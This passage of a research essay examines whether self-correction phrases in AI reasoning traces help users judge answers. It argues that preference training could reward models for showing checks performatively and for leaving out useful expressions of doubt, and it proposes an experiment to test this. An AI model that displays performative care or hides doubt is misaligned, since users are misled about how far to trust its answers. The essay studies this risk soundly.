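Without feedback, an adviser that gave four wrong answers in a row lost no influence over participants. They had apparently noticed something, because they rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but they didn't act on it. Even with feedback, most people followed an adviser that had been wrong every time.

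Another experiment in the series more closely resembles learning how far to trust a "wait". Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint giving an answer. The last hint was always wrong and contradicted an answer the participant had been confident about. Among people who received feedback, 25% followed the last hint if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people can learn from only four examples how far to rely on a bare cue, as long as they see the outcomes.

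A "wait" would be much harder to learn about, because it separates right answers from wrong ones less clearly. In the invented example near the start, answers with self-correction were right 60% of the time and the others 77%. Even with perfect records, a user would need to know whether each of about 250 answers was right to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A programmer whose code runs or crashes might get that much feedback, but someone asking about history or diet probably wouldn't. A model update could also make what the user had learned out of date.

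### When training rewards looking careful

Any display becomes less informative if training rewards a model for producing it. Preference training rewards replies that people rate highly. If raters slightly favour replies that appear to contain a check, displaying one increases the reward for wrong answers as well as right ones, so training favours displaying a check every time.

A model that is right 70% of the time might display a check in 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The diagnosticity, which is the ratio of those two rates, would be 2, and seeing a check would raise the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 82%. If training pushed the rates to 95% and 90%, the model would look more careful, but users would learn less from each check. The diagnosticity would fall to 1.06, and a check would raise the chance only from 70% to 71%.

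Sun and colleagues found that people accepted fewer answers when the reasoning ended with a hesitant sentence. If raters likewise give hesitant reasoning lower scores, rewards based on those scores could train a model to leave out expressions of doubt, including ones that would usefully warn users.

Some indirect evidence suggests that preference training could have such effects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research showing that reward models favour longer responses, and that fake references and rich formatting influence both human and AI judges. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested reflective wording itself, using AI judges that chose between pairs of answers. Models from the DeepSeek family often favoured the second answer. On one set of pairs, R1 agreed with the human preference 85% of the time when the preferred answer came second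 and 60% when it came first. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers strengthened this bias towards the second.

That phrase appeared between the two answers and wasn't part of either, so the experiment doesn't show that judges prefer answers that contain self-correction. Neither paper shows that preference training has made any model display more self-correction. Models mostly learn to write "wait" by imitation.

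Developers can reduce the risk of selecting for appeal by scoring only the final answer and not the reasoning trace, as basic reinforcement learning on checkable answers does. However, most users of commercial products see a summary or a progress note instead of the trace, and a company that used user ratings to choose the style of these would still be selecting for appeal. A safer reward would give credit when a check catches a real error and a penalty when it spoils a right answer.

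### An experiment to isolate the effect

To show whether readers can tell a correction that affected the reasoning from a performative one, an experiment would need to vary three things independently: whether the correction affected the reasoning, whether the reader sees it, and whether the final answer is right. Comparing traces with and without a displayed correction, as proposed earlier, wouldn't show this.

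Researchers could start by running an open-weight model many times on the same problems. They would then delete each correction in its reasoning, classing it as working if the final answer usually changed and performative if it didn't. They would keep only the problems where each kind of correction appeared both in traces with a right final answer and in traces with a wrong one. A working correction can still lead to a wrong answer, for example by replacing a right answer or by fixing only one of two mistakes.

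Each trace would have two versions of equal length, one that keeps the correction and one that gives the corrected figure from the start. Working and performative corrections should also match in length, position and number of figures, but keep the model's own wording. If they were identical, readers would have no difference to respond to.

This gives eight versions of each problem, and each participant would see only one. As in the study by Palod and colleagues, half the answers would be wrong and pay would depend on good judgement. Participants could decline an answer and win nothing, or accept it and win 25 cents if it was right but lose 25 cents if it was wrong. Someone who accepted everything would break even on average.

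If readers respond only to the appearance of care, showing a correction will raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, whether or not the correction influenced the answer. If seeing the correction helps readers judge, they will accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If the effect appears only with corrections that influenced the answer, that would suggest readers can tell them from corrections that didn't.

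Suppose working corrections widened the gap between how often users accept right and wrong answers by ten percentage points more than performative corrections did. A study would need about 12,000 independent judgements to detect this difference, or 750 people judging 16 answers each, and somewhat more in practice.

A second stage could use unedited traces and tell half the participants the right answer after each decision. That would show whether people can learn how much to rely on this model's corrections. Instead of the reflective wording, a third group could see a note of what changed and what the check covered, to test whether this evidence helps more than the wording does.
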